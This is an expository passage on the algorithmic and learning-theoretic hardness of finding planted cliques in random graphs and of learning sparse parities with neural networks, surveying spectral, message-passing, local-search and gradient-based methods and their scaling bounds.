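The simplest method picks the vertices with the most neighbours. In a purely random graph, a vertex has about $n/2$ neighbours, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$. Planting a clique of $k$ vertices gives each of them about $k/2$ extra neighbours. If $k=\sqrt n$, the excess is one standard deviation, and many vertices outside the clique exceed the average by more than that by chance. The largest chance excess among the $n$ vertices is of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that once $k$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{n\log n}$, the $k$ vertices with the most neighbours are almost certainly the clique.

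Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov removed the logarithm in 1998 with a spectral method, which uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix. The clique appears in the matrix as a k-by-k block of ones. When k is above about $\sqrt n$, this block pushes an eigenvalue outside the range that random edges produce, which is enough to detect the clique. Their algorithm needed $k\ge 10\sqrt n$ and time of order $n^3$ to recover it. Kunisky and Mao list a later method that repeatedly discards vertices with few neighbours and recovers cliques of size $1.26\sqrt n$ in time of order $n^2$.

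In 2015 Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari used message passing to lower the required clique size to $\sqrt{n/e}$, or about $0.61\sqrt n$. Their algorithm estimates how likely each vertex is to belong to the clique and repeatedly updates each estimate from the others, treating an edge to a likely member as evidence in favour and a missing edge as evidence against. A cleaning step then extracts the exact clique. The procedure takes time of order $n^2\log n$, only a logarithmic factor more than reading the graph. Deshpande and Montanari asked whether $\sqrt{n/e}$ might be a real limit for algorithms this fast.

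Kunisky and Mao's algorithms show where the number e comes from. They set $X_{ij}=+1$ if vertices i and j share an edge and $-1$ if they do not. Then they place a small shape on v vertices, such as a path, on the graph in every possible way. For each placement they multiply the signs along the shape's edges, then add up the products. In a random graph the products average zero, but a placement entirely inside the clique always contributes $+1$. The clique therefore shifts the total by about $k^v$, while the noise is of order $n^{v/2}$. Ignoring factors that depend only on v, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single shape is about $\lambda^v$, where $\lambda=k/\sqrt n$.

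If $\lambda$ is below 1, that ratio gets worse as the shape grows. But larger shapes are also far more numerous, and the noise in their counts is uncorrelated, so adding the counts together helps. If the number of shapes on v labelled vertices grows like $c^v\,v!$, then

$$\left(\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\right)^2\approx (c\lambda^2)^v,$$

which increases with v when $\lambda>1/\sqrt c$. For trees, c equals e, and this gives $\sqrt{n/e}$ again. Specialists already understood Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm as a way of counting signed trees. Kunisky and Mao add shapes of treewidth 2, which may contain loops but still come apart piece by piece almost as trees do. For these c is about 9.07, so the method works down to $0.332\sqrt n$.

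Richer families of shapes lower the constant further but take longer to count. For some families, the counts would be enough to detect cliques of size $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, below the conjectured threshold, but no one knows how to compute those counts in polynomial time.

Boosting, an idea from the 1998 paper, also finds smaller cliques by running longer. Suppose a graph of a million vertices hides a clique of 500, so that $\lambda=0.5$. Pick two vertices and keep only their common neighbours, about 250,000 of them. If both vertices are in the clique, the other 498 members all remain, and $\lambda$ doubles to about 1. A random pair lies in the clique about once in four million tries, so the algorithm must try many pairs. Kunisky and Mao use fast matrix multiplication to handle all the starting sets together, which takes less time than treating them one at a time. The table compares the resulting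 running times with those of message passing plus ordinary boosting. Each entry is the exponent of n in the running time.

| Clique size | Earlier methods | Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| $0.607\sqrt n$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $0.429\sqrt n$ | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| $0.303\sqrt n$ | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| $0.214\sqrt n$ | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| $0.107\sqrt n$ | 4.50 | 3.72 |
| $0.076\sqrt n$ | 5.00 | 4.20 |

The entry 2.37 is the matrix multiplication exponent that Kunisky and Mao used, which is already out of date. OpenAI lowered the exponent to below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4 in October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit construction that achieves 9/4. The clique algorithm for $0.303\sqrt n$ and the treewidth-2 method for $0.332\sqrt n$ therefore both run in time of about $n^{2.25}$. In November OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem states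 that the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has formalised the result in Lean for methods that do not use division, but that no specialist has yet publicly assessed it. Kunisky and Mao had noted that if the exponent were 2, as many researchers expected, their treewidth-2 method would take nearly linear time and so answer Deshpande and Montanari's question, but an exponent of exactly 9/4 would rule that answer out.

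Halving the clique size adds roughly one power of n to the running time, so for any fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$, however small, some polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique of that size. For a clique of size $n^{0.4}$, however, $\lambda=n^{-0.1}$ shrinks as the graph grows, and the required power of n rises without limit. The remaining conjecture, as Kunisky and Mao state it, is that for every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection when $k\le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$. This is slightly weaker than conjecturing hardness for all clique sizes that grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. An algorithm for cliques of size $\sqrt n/\log n$ would be a major advance but would not contradict Kunisky and Mao's version.

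### Local search and its starting point

All of these methods exploit the structure of the problem. Mark Jerrum, who proposed planted clique in 1992, studied a general-purpose search called the Metropolis process. It maintains a clique and randomly adds or removes one vertex at a time, with a bias toward larger cliques. Jerrum showed that the process can take more than polynomial time when the planted clique is well below $\sqrt n$ in size. For years this was the main argument that the problem is hard in that range. Jerrum also remarked that failure above $\sqrt n$, where other algorithms succeed, would be a "severe indictment" of the method.

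Three decades later, Zongchen Chen, Elchanan Mossel and Ilias Zadik proved that the process does fail when started from the empty set, missing planted cliques of size $n^\alpha$ for every $\alpha<1$. With $\alpha=0.9$ and a million vertices, such a clique would contain a quarter of the vertices, and each member's number of neighbours would be about 250 standard deviations above the average. Kučera's method would easily find it. Jerrum's result is poor evidence for a barrier at $\sqrt n$, since the process also fails on very easy instances.

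Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu (2023), in *Finding Planted Cliques Using Gradient Descent*, repaired the search by letting it pass through sets that are not cliques. For any set U of vertices, let $|E(U)|$ be the number of edges inside it. Their energy function is

$$H(U)=-|E(U)|+\gamma\left[\binom{|U|}{2}-|E(U)|\right].$$

The first term lowers the energy by one for each edge in U. The bracket counts the pairs in U that lack an edge, and each of those raises the energy by $\gamma$. A clique has no such pairs, so its bracket is zero. With $\gamma=4$, a clique of 100 vertices has energy $-4{,}950$, while a typical random set of 100, with half its pairs connected, has energy of about $+7{,}425$. For any $\gamma>1$, the planted clique almost certainly has the lowest energy of all sets if k is at least some fixed power of n.

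Here gradient descent means trying every addition or removal of a single vertex and making the one that lowers the energy most. Suppose a vertex in U has d neighbours there. Removing it changes the energy by

$$(1+\gamma)\,d-\gamma\,(|U|-1).$$

With $\gamma=4$, removing a vertex from U lowers the energy when it is connected to less than 80% of the rest of U, and adding an outside vertex lowers the energy when it is connected to more than 80% of U.

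The search starts with U equal to the whole graph. Every vertex is connected to about half of the others, so any removal lowers the energy, and removing the vertex with the fewest neighbours lowers it most. Clique members have about $k/2$ extra neighbours, so the search mostly removes other vertices at first. As the set shrinks, this advantage grows relative to the random variation in neighbour counts. With m vertices left, that variation is only about $\sqrt m/2$, while the surviving clique members are still all connected to one another. Eventually clique members make up most of the set and pass the 80% test. The search then adds back the clique members it had removed and drops the remaining outsiders. The scale $\sqrt n$ comes from the start of the search, when the clique's advantage has to be comparable with the random variation.

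Gheissari and colleagues proved that for $\gamma>3$ and k above a sufficiently large multiple of $\sqrt n$, the search ends exactly at the planted clique within $n+2k$ steps, with probability as close to 1 as desired. They do not give the multiple explicitly. In their simulation with 5,000 vertices, descent from the full graph recovered a planted clique of 70 vertices, just under $\sqrt n$.

Descent from the empty set failed in the same simulation, and they prove that it fails for every clique size up to $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$. A vertex can now join only if it is connected to most of a very small set, so the search builds up a near-clique. Almost all the vertices it could choose lie outside the planted clique, and a random graph has an enormous number of small near-cliques. The search reaches one with about $\log n$ vertices and no planted members, and any single change from there raises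 the energy. The proof compares this run with a run on the same graph before the clique was planted. The two runs are identical because the search stops before it encounters any of the added edges.

Neither starting point contains information about the clique, and the energy function is the same in both cases, but the two paths differ in which local minima they can encounter. Apart from the clique itself, the energy function has no local minima larger than order $\log n$, so descent from the full graph reaches the clique before it can get stuck elsewhere. The method also doesn't depend on the clique's vertices having the highest degrees. It still works if an adversary gives nearly $n^{3/4}$ ordinary vertices enough extra edges that the highest-degree vertices are no longer the clique's.

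### Networks trained on many graphs

Levinas and Louzoun (2022), in *Planted Dense Subgraphs in Dense Random Graphs Can Be Recovered*, trained a graph neural network called PYGON to find cliques in graphs outside its training data. They generated random graphs, planted a clique in each, and labelled each vertex 1 if it was in the clique and 0 otherwise. For each setting they used 20 graphs and rotated their roles, so that each training run had 12 graphs for training, four for deciding when to stop and four for testing. All graphs in a run had the same clique size and the same number of vertices, n, so the 12 training graphs provided 12n labelled vertices.

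The network receives a few numbers for each vertex. In one version this is only the vertex's degree, its number of neighbours. In the other it is a pair of counts, of the triangles and of the three-vertex paths that contain the vertex. Five layers then process these numbers. If $H^{(l)}$ is the table of numbers after layer l, with one row per vertex, the next layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde A\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l+1)}\big),$$

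where W is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrix $\tilde A$ describes the graph, with a positive entry for each edge and a negative one for each missing edge. Training adjusts the size of the negative entries and of the entries on the diagonal. The last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every vertex. Because clique members are rare, the loss gives them more weight, so that the clique as a whole counts as much as everything else.

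The negative entries were crucial. Standard graph networks combine information only from neighbours, which suits sparse graphs, but in this problem a missing edge is as informative as an edge. The network's design therefore contains much of the algorithm before training begins. Without the nonlinear functions and learned weights, the network would just multiply repeatedly by $\tilde A$, which is the usual way to compute a leading eigenvector, as in the spectral method. With them, it resembles message passing with five rounds and adjustable rules. Levinas and Louzoun also tried ordinary feedforward and convolutional networks in place of the graph layers, but these failed to learn the task. Their experiments show that gradient descent can tune an algorithm of roughly the right form, but provide no evidence that it would discover one from scratch.

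They tested graphs of 128 to 8,192 vertices. For each graph size, they looked for the clique size $k$ at which half of the clique was among the $2k$ vertices with the highest scores. At about that clique size, a cleaning procedure similar to Deshpande and Montanari's recovered the full clique in roughly half of the graphs. The fitted thresholds were $0.825\sqrt n$ with the three-vertex counts and $0.866\sqrt n$ with degrees alone, or cliques of about 75 and 78 vertices in a graph of 8,192.

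For message passing, Levinas and Louzoun used the theoretical value of $0.606\sqrt n$, or 55 vertices at that size. The network needs a clique about 36% larger, though they describe its performance as close to this value. The two figures also reflect different standards, since message passing is proven to recover the whole clique with probability approaching 1 as n grows, whereas the network's figure is the clique size at which it succeeds about half the time. Message passing took 42 seconds on 20 graphs, and the network took under 50, not counting training.

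The network's main advantage is its flexibility. When retrained on new graphs with the same settings, it also recovered cliques with a few edges missing, directed versions of cliques, two-sided structures, and random sets in which 90% of pairs are connected, all at sizes proportional to $\sqrt n$. The clique algorithms that Levinas and Louzoun compared it with did not adapt like this. However, a network trained on one structure did much worse on another, so each had learned something fairly specific.

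Levinas and Louzoun state that their network does not break the $\sqrt n$ barrier. They suggest that any score based on counts around a vertex will have random variation of at least order $\sqrt n$, which would hide a smaller clique. This is a reasonable explanation of why networks like theirs don't break the barrier, but it is weaker support for their broader conjecture that no polynomial-time learning algorithm can do better, because an algorithm need not score vertices by such counts.

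### Telling a constant from an exponent

None of these methods goes below the $\sqrt n$ scale, though some searches find cliques smaller than $\sqrt{n/e}$. Levinas and Louzoun describe a greedy search by Raffaele Marino and Scott Kirkpatrick. One version reached about $0.664\sqrt n$ in time of order $n^3$, and slower versions went below $\sqrt{n/e}$. They also describe a parallel tempering method, which runs many randomised searches at different noise levels and swaps states between them. Even for cliques of $\sqrt n$ vertices, it takes time of about $n^{3.96}$, ignoring logarithms. Such results are not surprising for that running time, because Kunisky and Mao's algorithms provably reach $0.076\sqrt n$ in slightly more time, $n^{4.2}$.

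An experiment could in principle reveal a better exponent, but this is very hard at ordinary graph sizes. Levinas and Louzoun's graphs span a factor of 64 in $n$, so a threshold proportional to $\sqrt n$ grows by a factor of 8 over that range. If the true threshold were proportional to $n^{0.45}$ and agreed with their fit at 1,024 vertices, it would differ from the fit by one vertex for the smallest graphs and by about seven for the largest (67 instead of 75). A modest change in the network's accuracy with graph size could produce or hide such a difference.

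The smallest graphs are misleading for another reason. At 128 vertices, the fitted formula gives a clique size of about 9. A purely random graph of that size contains around 280 cliques of 9 vertices on average, so no method could single out the planted one. The two thresholds are far apart in large graphs but not yet separated at this size, so a fit that includes such small graphs mixes their effects.

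Suppose instead that a future network found cliques of size $n^{0.4}$. In graphs of up to about 61,000 vertices, those cliques are larger than $0.332\sqrt n$, so its results would look no better than those of a known algorithm with a good constant. The cliques would fall below $0.214\sqrt n$ only in graphs with more than about 5 million vertices. If the exponent were 0.45, falling below $0.332\sqrt n$ would take nearly 4 billion vertices. Levinas and Louzoun put the limit of their method at 10,000 to 20,000 vertices, because the full adjacency matrix has to fit in GPU memory.

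The proven constants are also not a reliable benchmark at these sizes, because they describe the limit of very large $n$. Kunisky and Mao's proof uses shapes with at most $\log n/(5\log\log n)$ vertices, which is about one when the graph has a million vertices. On any graph that fits in a computer, an algorithm may do better or worse than its constant.

Accuracy slightly above chance proves even less. Edge counting always provides a faint signal, and Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, calculated how much an efficient test can get from it. They measure a test's advantage on a scale from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfection. If the planted clique conjecture is true, then for cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ the best possible advantage in polynomial time is about

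$$\frac{k^2}{\sqrt{\pi}\,n},$$

and simply checking whether the graph has more edges than average achieves it. For a clique of 16 in a graph of 1,000 vertices, this means guessing correctly about 53.5% of the time, which some 800 test graphs would be enough to distinguish from a coin toss. At a million vertices and a clique of 251, again about $n^{0.4}$, the figure falls to 50.9%. A network that "detects" small cliques this well may only have learned to count edges.

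Someone who wants to hide a clique can also remove that clue. Nagda and Raghavendra plant cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ in another way, adjusting the rest of the graph so that low-degree tests reveal almost nothing. Under the same conjecture, no polynomial-time test then has an advantage above $n^{-D}$, where D is any constant chosen in advance.

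## Learning a parity of a few hidden bits

All the examples of a sparse parity depend on the same hidden bits, so training can store information about those bits in the network's weights. Parity therefore tests what training itself can find more directly than planted clique does.

### No credit for a nearly right guess

The mathematics is simplest if each bit is written as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. An example is then a string x of n random signs, and its label is the product of the signs at k secret positions:

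$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i ,$$

where S is the secret set. The product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the chosen signs are −1, so this is the same odd-or-even rule as before.

Suppose that n = 50 and k = 4, the secret positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a learner guesses 1, 2, 3 and 5. Multiplying the guess's prediction by the true label cancels the three shared signs, because each of them squared is 1. This leaves $x_4x_5$, the product of two independent coin tosses, which averages zero. The product of prediction and label also averages zero for every other wrong set, so a guess with three of the four positions right predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, no better than a guess with none right. Single bits have no correlation with the label either.

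In principle, very few examples are enough to determine the hidden set. A wrong set agrees with each new example half the time, so it fits all m examples with probability $2^{-m}$. There are 230,300 ways to choose 4 positions from 50, so after 30 examples the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is about 0.0002. In general, a number of examples proportional to $k\log n$ is enough to rule out the wrong sets, but finding the one set that fits is difficult.

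For statistical query (SQ) algorithms, the lack of partial credit leads to a proven lower bound. Because parities have no correlation with one another, the squared correlations of any bounded function with all of them add up to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can therefore have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with a given query. If the secret is not among them, a reply of zero is within the tolerance, so each query eliminates at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 100 candidates out of 230,300, and the algorithm needs about 2,300 queries. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the general bound for T queries as

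$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\ \ge\ \Omega(n^k).$$

At any constant tolerance, the number of queries must grow like $n^k$, as it does in exhaustive search. Restricting the queries to correlational ones makes no difference for parity. The label is always +1 or −1, so any function of the input and label is the sum of a function of the input alone and the label times another function of the input.

Gaussian elimination avoids this bound, but only when the labels contain no errors. Researchers believe that every algorithm needs time $n^{\Omega(k)}$ when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, and some cryptography relies on this assumption.

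### What happened when networks were trained

Before 2022, most positive results on learning parities relied on very large networks or on inputs that revealed part of the answer. Barak and colleagues used uniformly random bits and fairly ordinary networks. They tried fifteen designs, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and networks with a single neuron whose output rises and falls like a wave. They trained these using SGD with fresh examples at every step, for n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 and used three kinds of random initialisation and three loss functions.

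For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, and two-layer networks barely wide enough to represent the parity also succeeded, but both needed batches of at least 16.

In almost all of the designs, the error stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell abruptly to zero. Several observations suggest that the network was not just trying settings at random until it hit the answer, although the loss curve alone would fit that explanation. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network received. Widening the network, even to three million neurons, gave little of the speed-up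 that running many random searches in parallel would give.

A network with 100 neurons learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 even when 49% of the training labels were wrong. Gaussian elimination fails with far less noise than that, so the networks were not using it either.

Training time grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$ for small n, where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the network. An algorithm near the SQ limit would scale in this general way, but the problems were too small to determine the exponent precisely. In further experiments with larger n, the exponent was larger. Barak and colleagues suggest that the weights drift while the network is still accumulating evidence, so later examples are no longer used to estimate the same gradient as earlier ones.

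They also trained networks by reusing a fixed set of examples. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, networks could learn the parity from far fewer than $n^k$ examples. With an intermediate number of examples, they first memorised the training set while failing on new examples, and found the parity only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

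### The Fourier gap

The secret positions already show up in the first population gradient, if it is known precisely enough. Consider a single neuron that outputs $\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$, with every weight equal to 1, and a loss of minus the label times the output. The slope of the loss with respect to weight i is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{x_1+\dots+x_n\ge 0\}\,\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if at least half the signs are positive and 0 otherwise, so it amounts to a majority vote. The rest of the expression, $y\,x_i$, depends on whether position i is in the secret set:

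- If i is secret, $x_i$ cancels one factor of the label and leaves a product of k − 1 signs.
- If i is not secret, $x_i$ adds a factor and gives a product of k + 1 signs.

Each slope is thus the correlation of a majority vote with a parity, which has k − 1 bits if the slope is for a secret position and k + 1 bits otherwise. A majority vote has some correlation with every parity of an odd number of bits, and this correlation shrinks with the number of bits j, on the order of $n^{-j/2}$. The slopes are therefore of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ at secret positions and $n^{-(k+1)/2}$ elsewhere. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with parities are its Fourier coefficients.

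This argument applies to even k. For odd k, both correlations with the majority vote are zero, so the neuron needs a bias term (a constant added to its input) to break the symmetry.

For n = 50 and k = 4, ignoring constant factors, the secret positions have slopes of about $50^{-1.5}\approx 0.003$ and the others about $50^{-2.5}\approx 0.00006$. Detecting a signal of size s takes about $1/s^2$ examples, so separating the two groups takes about $50^3=125{,}000$. Exhaustive search would check up to 230,300 sets of four positions.

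The constants matter at this size. Barak and colleagues give an exact formula for odd n, and at n = 51 it gives slopes of about 0.00115 and 0.00007, a ratio of about 16 rather than 50. It takes about 380,000 examples to shrink the sampling error to the size of the larger slope, and reliably identifying all four positions would take several times more. Exhaustive search needs only about 30 examples, and a computer can check all 230,300 sets against them very quickly, so gradient descent is a poor choice for learning one small parity.

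The mechanism does achieve the best scaling the SQ bound allows. The gradient consists of n averages, each needed to a precision of about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Putting T = n and this tolerance into the bound gives $n\cdot n^{k-1}=n^k$, which is the minimum. The network gets around the lack of partial credit by measuring n very weak correlations together and comparing their sizes, but reaching the required precision takes as much work as the search this method replaces.

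Barak and colleagues turned this into a proof for two-layer networks. For even k, a network whose width depends on k but not on n learns the parity if its first batch has somewhat more than $n^k$ examples. A single step on the first layer makes the secret positions stand out, and the remaining training adjusts only the second layer. The proof requires initial weights of exactly +1 or −1 and a huge batch, but the experiments succeeded with other initial weights and with batches of one example. For 15 input bits, Barak and colleagues also computed the gap exactly under two common random initialisations, and it was often comparable to the majority vote's gap. This suggests that the same mechanism operates under those initialisations, though nobody has proved it.

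### Why the loss stays flat

With small batches, each secret weight makes a random walk with a slight drift. After t single-example steps, the drift has moved it by about 0.0028t (in units of the learning rate), while random fluctuation has moved every weight by about $\sqrt t$. At 10,000 steps the drift is roughly 28 and the fluctuation 100, so noise still hides the progress. By a million steps the drift has grown to 2,800 and the fluctuation to only 1,000.

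The loss would stay flat even without noise, because the label depends on all the secret bits together. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which this can be worked out exactly. It divides the inputs into k equal groups, with one secret bit in each, and multiplies together k weighted sums, one for each group. Under the population gradient, the weight on each secret bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 secret weights, and the remaining weights do not move. If all the weights start at 1 and k = 4, the secret weights follow

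$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v^3,\qquad v(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}},$$

so they grow slowly at first and without limit as t approaches 1/2.

Suppose each group has 100 bits. The other 99 weights in a group add random noise of size about 10, so the secret bit has little influence on its group's sum until v is close to 10. Halfway through training, v has risen to 1.41, but accuracy is still 50.0% to one decimal place. After 99% of the training time, v reaches 10 and accuracy is about 61%. Accuracy then rises to 100% in the last 1%. The learning process does not change at the sudden drop. The weights have been growing all along, but while the four signals are weak, their product has almost no effect on the predictions.

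For this reason, Barak and colleagues looked for measures of progress other than the loss. One was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. During the plateau, it grew visibly faster than it would have if only noise were moving the weights. In some networks the Fourier gap also widened during training, which their theory does not explain. These measurements show that a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a network isn't learning. However, Barak and colleagues already knew which weights mattered when they plotted them individually, and someone monitoring an unknown task would not have that knowledge.

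### Matching the bound, and trading width for data

Barak and colleagues' proof uses about $n^{k+1}$ examples, more than the Fourier gap suggests are needed. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about $n^{k-1}$, leaving out powers of $\log n$. For n = 50 and k = 4, ignoring constants, the number falls from 312 million to 125,000. Each example contributes a gradient with n entries for each neuron, so the total number of queries is about $n^k$, which matches the SQ bound. According to the paper, no earlier proof for a gradient-based method had matched it for general k.

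The method is a version of sign SGD, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount, regardless of the size of its slope. This version leaves a weight unchanged if the size of its slope is below a threshold. Each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k, which makes the population gradient exactly zero at positions outside the secret set. At the secret positions, the gradient's size is k! (24 for k = 4) when the initial weights are all +1 or −1. The slope from a single example has random variation of order $n^{(k-1)/2}$, so a batch of about $n^{k-1}$ examples is enough to get the thresholded signs right.

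From then on, the weights follow a simple rule. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta$ at each step, and the sign term adds or subtracts $\eta$ at the secret positions only. There are three cases:

- Weights outside the secret set receive no sign term and shrink towards zero.
- In about half the neurons, the initial signs are such that the added $\eta$ exactly offsets the decay, so the secret weights stay at +1 or −1.
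- In the other neurons the sign term pushes the secret weights towards zero as well, and the whole neuron fades away.

The surviving neurons depend only on the secret bits, and together they compute the parity. The number of steps needed is proportional to $k\log n$. With $\eta=0.1$, $n=50$ and $k=4$, about 200 steps would make the unwanted weights negligible.

The result proves that a gradient method can reach the bound, but the designer has to know how many bits are secret, because the power in each neuron and the threshold both depend on that number, k. The method also treats each input coordinate separately, and Kou and colleagues note that it might do worse if the data came in an unknown coordinate system. In some settings, sign SGD behaves much like Adam, a standard method for training large models, so it is less artificial than it may seem.

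Networks can also use fewer examples if their neurons are more varied. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) describe a network in which each neuron reads only a pool of s input bits instead of all n. A majority-like response over a smaller pool has stronger correlations, of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$. But a neuron can reveal a secret bit only if its pool contains the other k − 1 secret bits, so the network needs about $(n/s)^{k-1}$ different pools. The table shows this trade-off for n = 50 and k = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

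| Bits per pool | Signal | Examples needed | Pools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 | 125,000 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 8,000 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 125 | 1,000 |

The product of the last two columns is always about $n^{k-1}$. Singh and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which applies when the neurons have no negative weights and an adversary may choose the error in each slope. Their result depends on the number of substantially different functions the neurons compute, not the number of neurons. This may be why extra width helped so little in Barak and colleagues' experiments, where every neuron read all the bits.

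Converting adversarial errors into numbers of examples again relies on the rule of thumb that the tolerance equals the sampling error. Singh and colleagues leave open whether a gradient method that works on individual examples could do better.

### Labels that reveal the secret in stages

All of these costs come from having to find k bits at once. If the label also contains simpler terms, a network can find the bits one after another. Compare two labels that depend on the same four secret bits:

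$$x_1x_2x_3x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4 .$$

The second is called a staircase. Its first term correlates strongly with $x_1$, so the weight on that bit grows quickly. Once a neuron responds to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ makes $x_2$ as easy to find as $x_1$ was. The third and fourth bits follow in the same way.

*SGD learning on neural networks* generalises this with a quantity called the leap. A label can be written as a sum of products of bits. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The paper conjectures that SGD with one fresh example per step needs about $n^{L-1}$ steps for a label of leap L, and about n steps if L is 1. The following table applies this to n = 50, ignoring constants and logarithms.

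| Label | Leap | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 125,000 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 3 | 2,500 |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | 50 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | 50 |

The extra terms don't help kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features instead of learning new ones. These methods need on the order of $n^4$ examples, about 6 million here, for each of the four labels.

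One experiment used 100 input bits and a label with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The loss fell in four drops separated by plateaus, and the plateau lengths were consistent with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The proofs cover only certain labels on Gaussian inputs, with the two layers trained separately and the weights kept within bounds. For random bits, the upper bound on training time is still a conjecture, and it excludes some special choices of coefficients for which training is known to be slower. A proven lower bound for correlational queries on bits grows like $n^L$, which agrees with the conjecture once the computation of n slopes per step is included.

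Worked solutions can provide intermediate terms too. Suppose each training example shows the running product after each secret bit, so that it lists $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and then the label. The first product always equals one input bit and is uncorrelated with the other 49. Multiplying each later product by the one before it also leaves a single input bit. A learner therefore has to compare at most 4 × 50 = 200 possibilities instead of 230,300 sets of four bits. A language model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before an answer, could take this form.

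This count measures only the information in the extra labels, and does not prove that a particular network would learn from them. The saving also requires someone who already knows which bits are secret to supervise the steps. If training checks only the final answer, a chain of thought that multiplies three secret bits and one wrong bit is right half the time, the same as one that multiplies four wrong bits.

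### Inputs that reveal the secret

The zero correlations also depend on the input bits being uniform and independent. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 3/4, so it averages 1/2. The label times a secret bit is then a product of three bits and averages 1/8. If the label and that bit were unrelated, the average would be 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32. The difference is about 0.09 for a secret bit and exactly zero for any other bit. By the same rough rule as before, detecting a secret bit takes on the order of 100 examples, compared with 125,000 for uniform bits.

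Researchers can design training to exploit this. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Emmanuel Abbe, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi that a number of examples proportional to n is enough if the data mix sparse and dense inputs and training presents them in a suitable order.

Correlations between the inputs can help even more. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) studies data in which a small number N of hidden bits control many observed features. Each feature is a noisy copy of one hidden bit, and the features that copy the same bit form a cluster. The label can be any function of the N hidden bits, including their parity. One example from the paper is genetics, where a few biological programs may regulate large groups of genes.

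If the copies are informative enough, the number of examples needed grows only like $(\log d)^2$, where d is the number of observed features. For example, there might be four clusters of 1,000 features each, where every feature is a copy of its hidden bit with a 40% chance of being flipped. A single feature is weak evidence of the hidden bit, but the sum over a cluster is about +200 or −200, depending on the bit, with a standard deviation of only 31. Adding up the features recovers the hidden bit almost perfectly, and the four hidden bits, which determine the label, have only 16 possible combinations.

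The network is not given the clusters in advance. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that, with suitable neurons, one gradient step on the first layer makes these combinations easy to separate. The second layer can then fit any label. Their proof assumes that the layers are trained separately and that the neurons are polynomial.

The theorem treats N as fixed, but the network's width grows like $2^N$ and the number of steps on the second layer like $4^N$. For four hidden bits these factors are 16 and 256. If the label were a parity of 4 out of 50 hidden bits, the width factor alone would be about $10^{15}$. Clustering makes each hidden bit easy to read, but when there are many, training still has to identify which ones determine the label.

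## Parities of many bits, and networks built to imitate other algorithms

When the secret set may contain any number of the n bits, gradient descent does far worse than Gaussian elimination, a textbook method. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, the label of a noise-free example is the sum modulo 2 of the bits at the secret positions. Each example therefore gives an equation in n unknowns, one for each position, which record whether that position is in the set. Gaussian elimination finds the unknowns once the examples include n independent equations, and n + 10 random examples are enough about 99.9% of the time. For n = 30, this means 40 examples and tens of thousands of elementary operations.

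Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on the same problem. They chose the secret positions at random and used one hidden layer of 10n neurons, wide enough to represent every parity of n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around n = 30, the network did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training.

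### Why the gradient does not identify the parity

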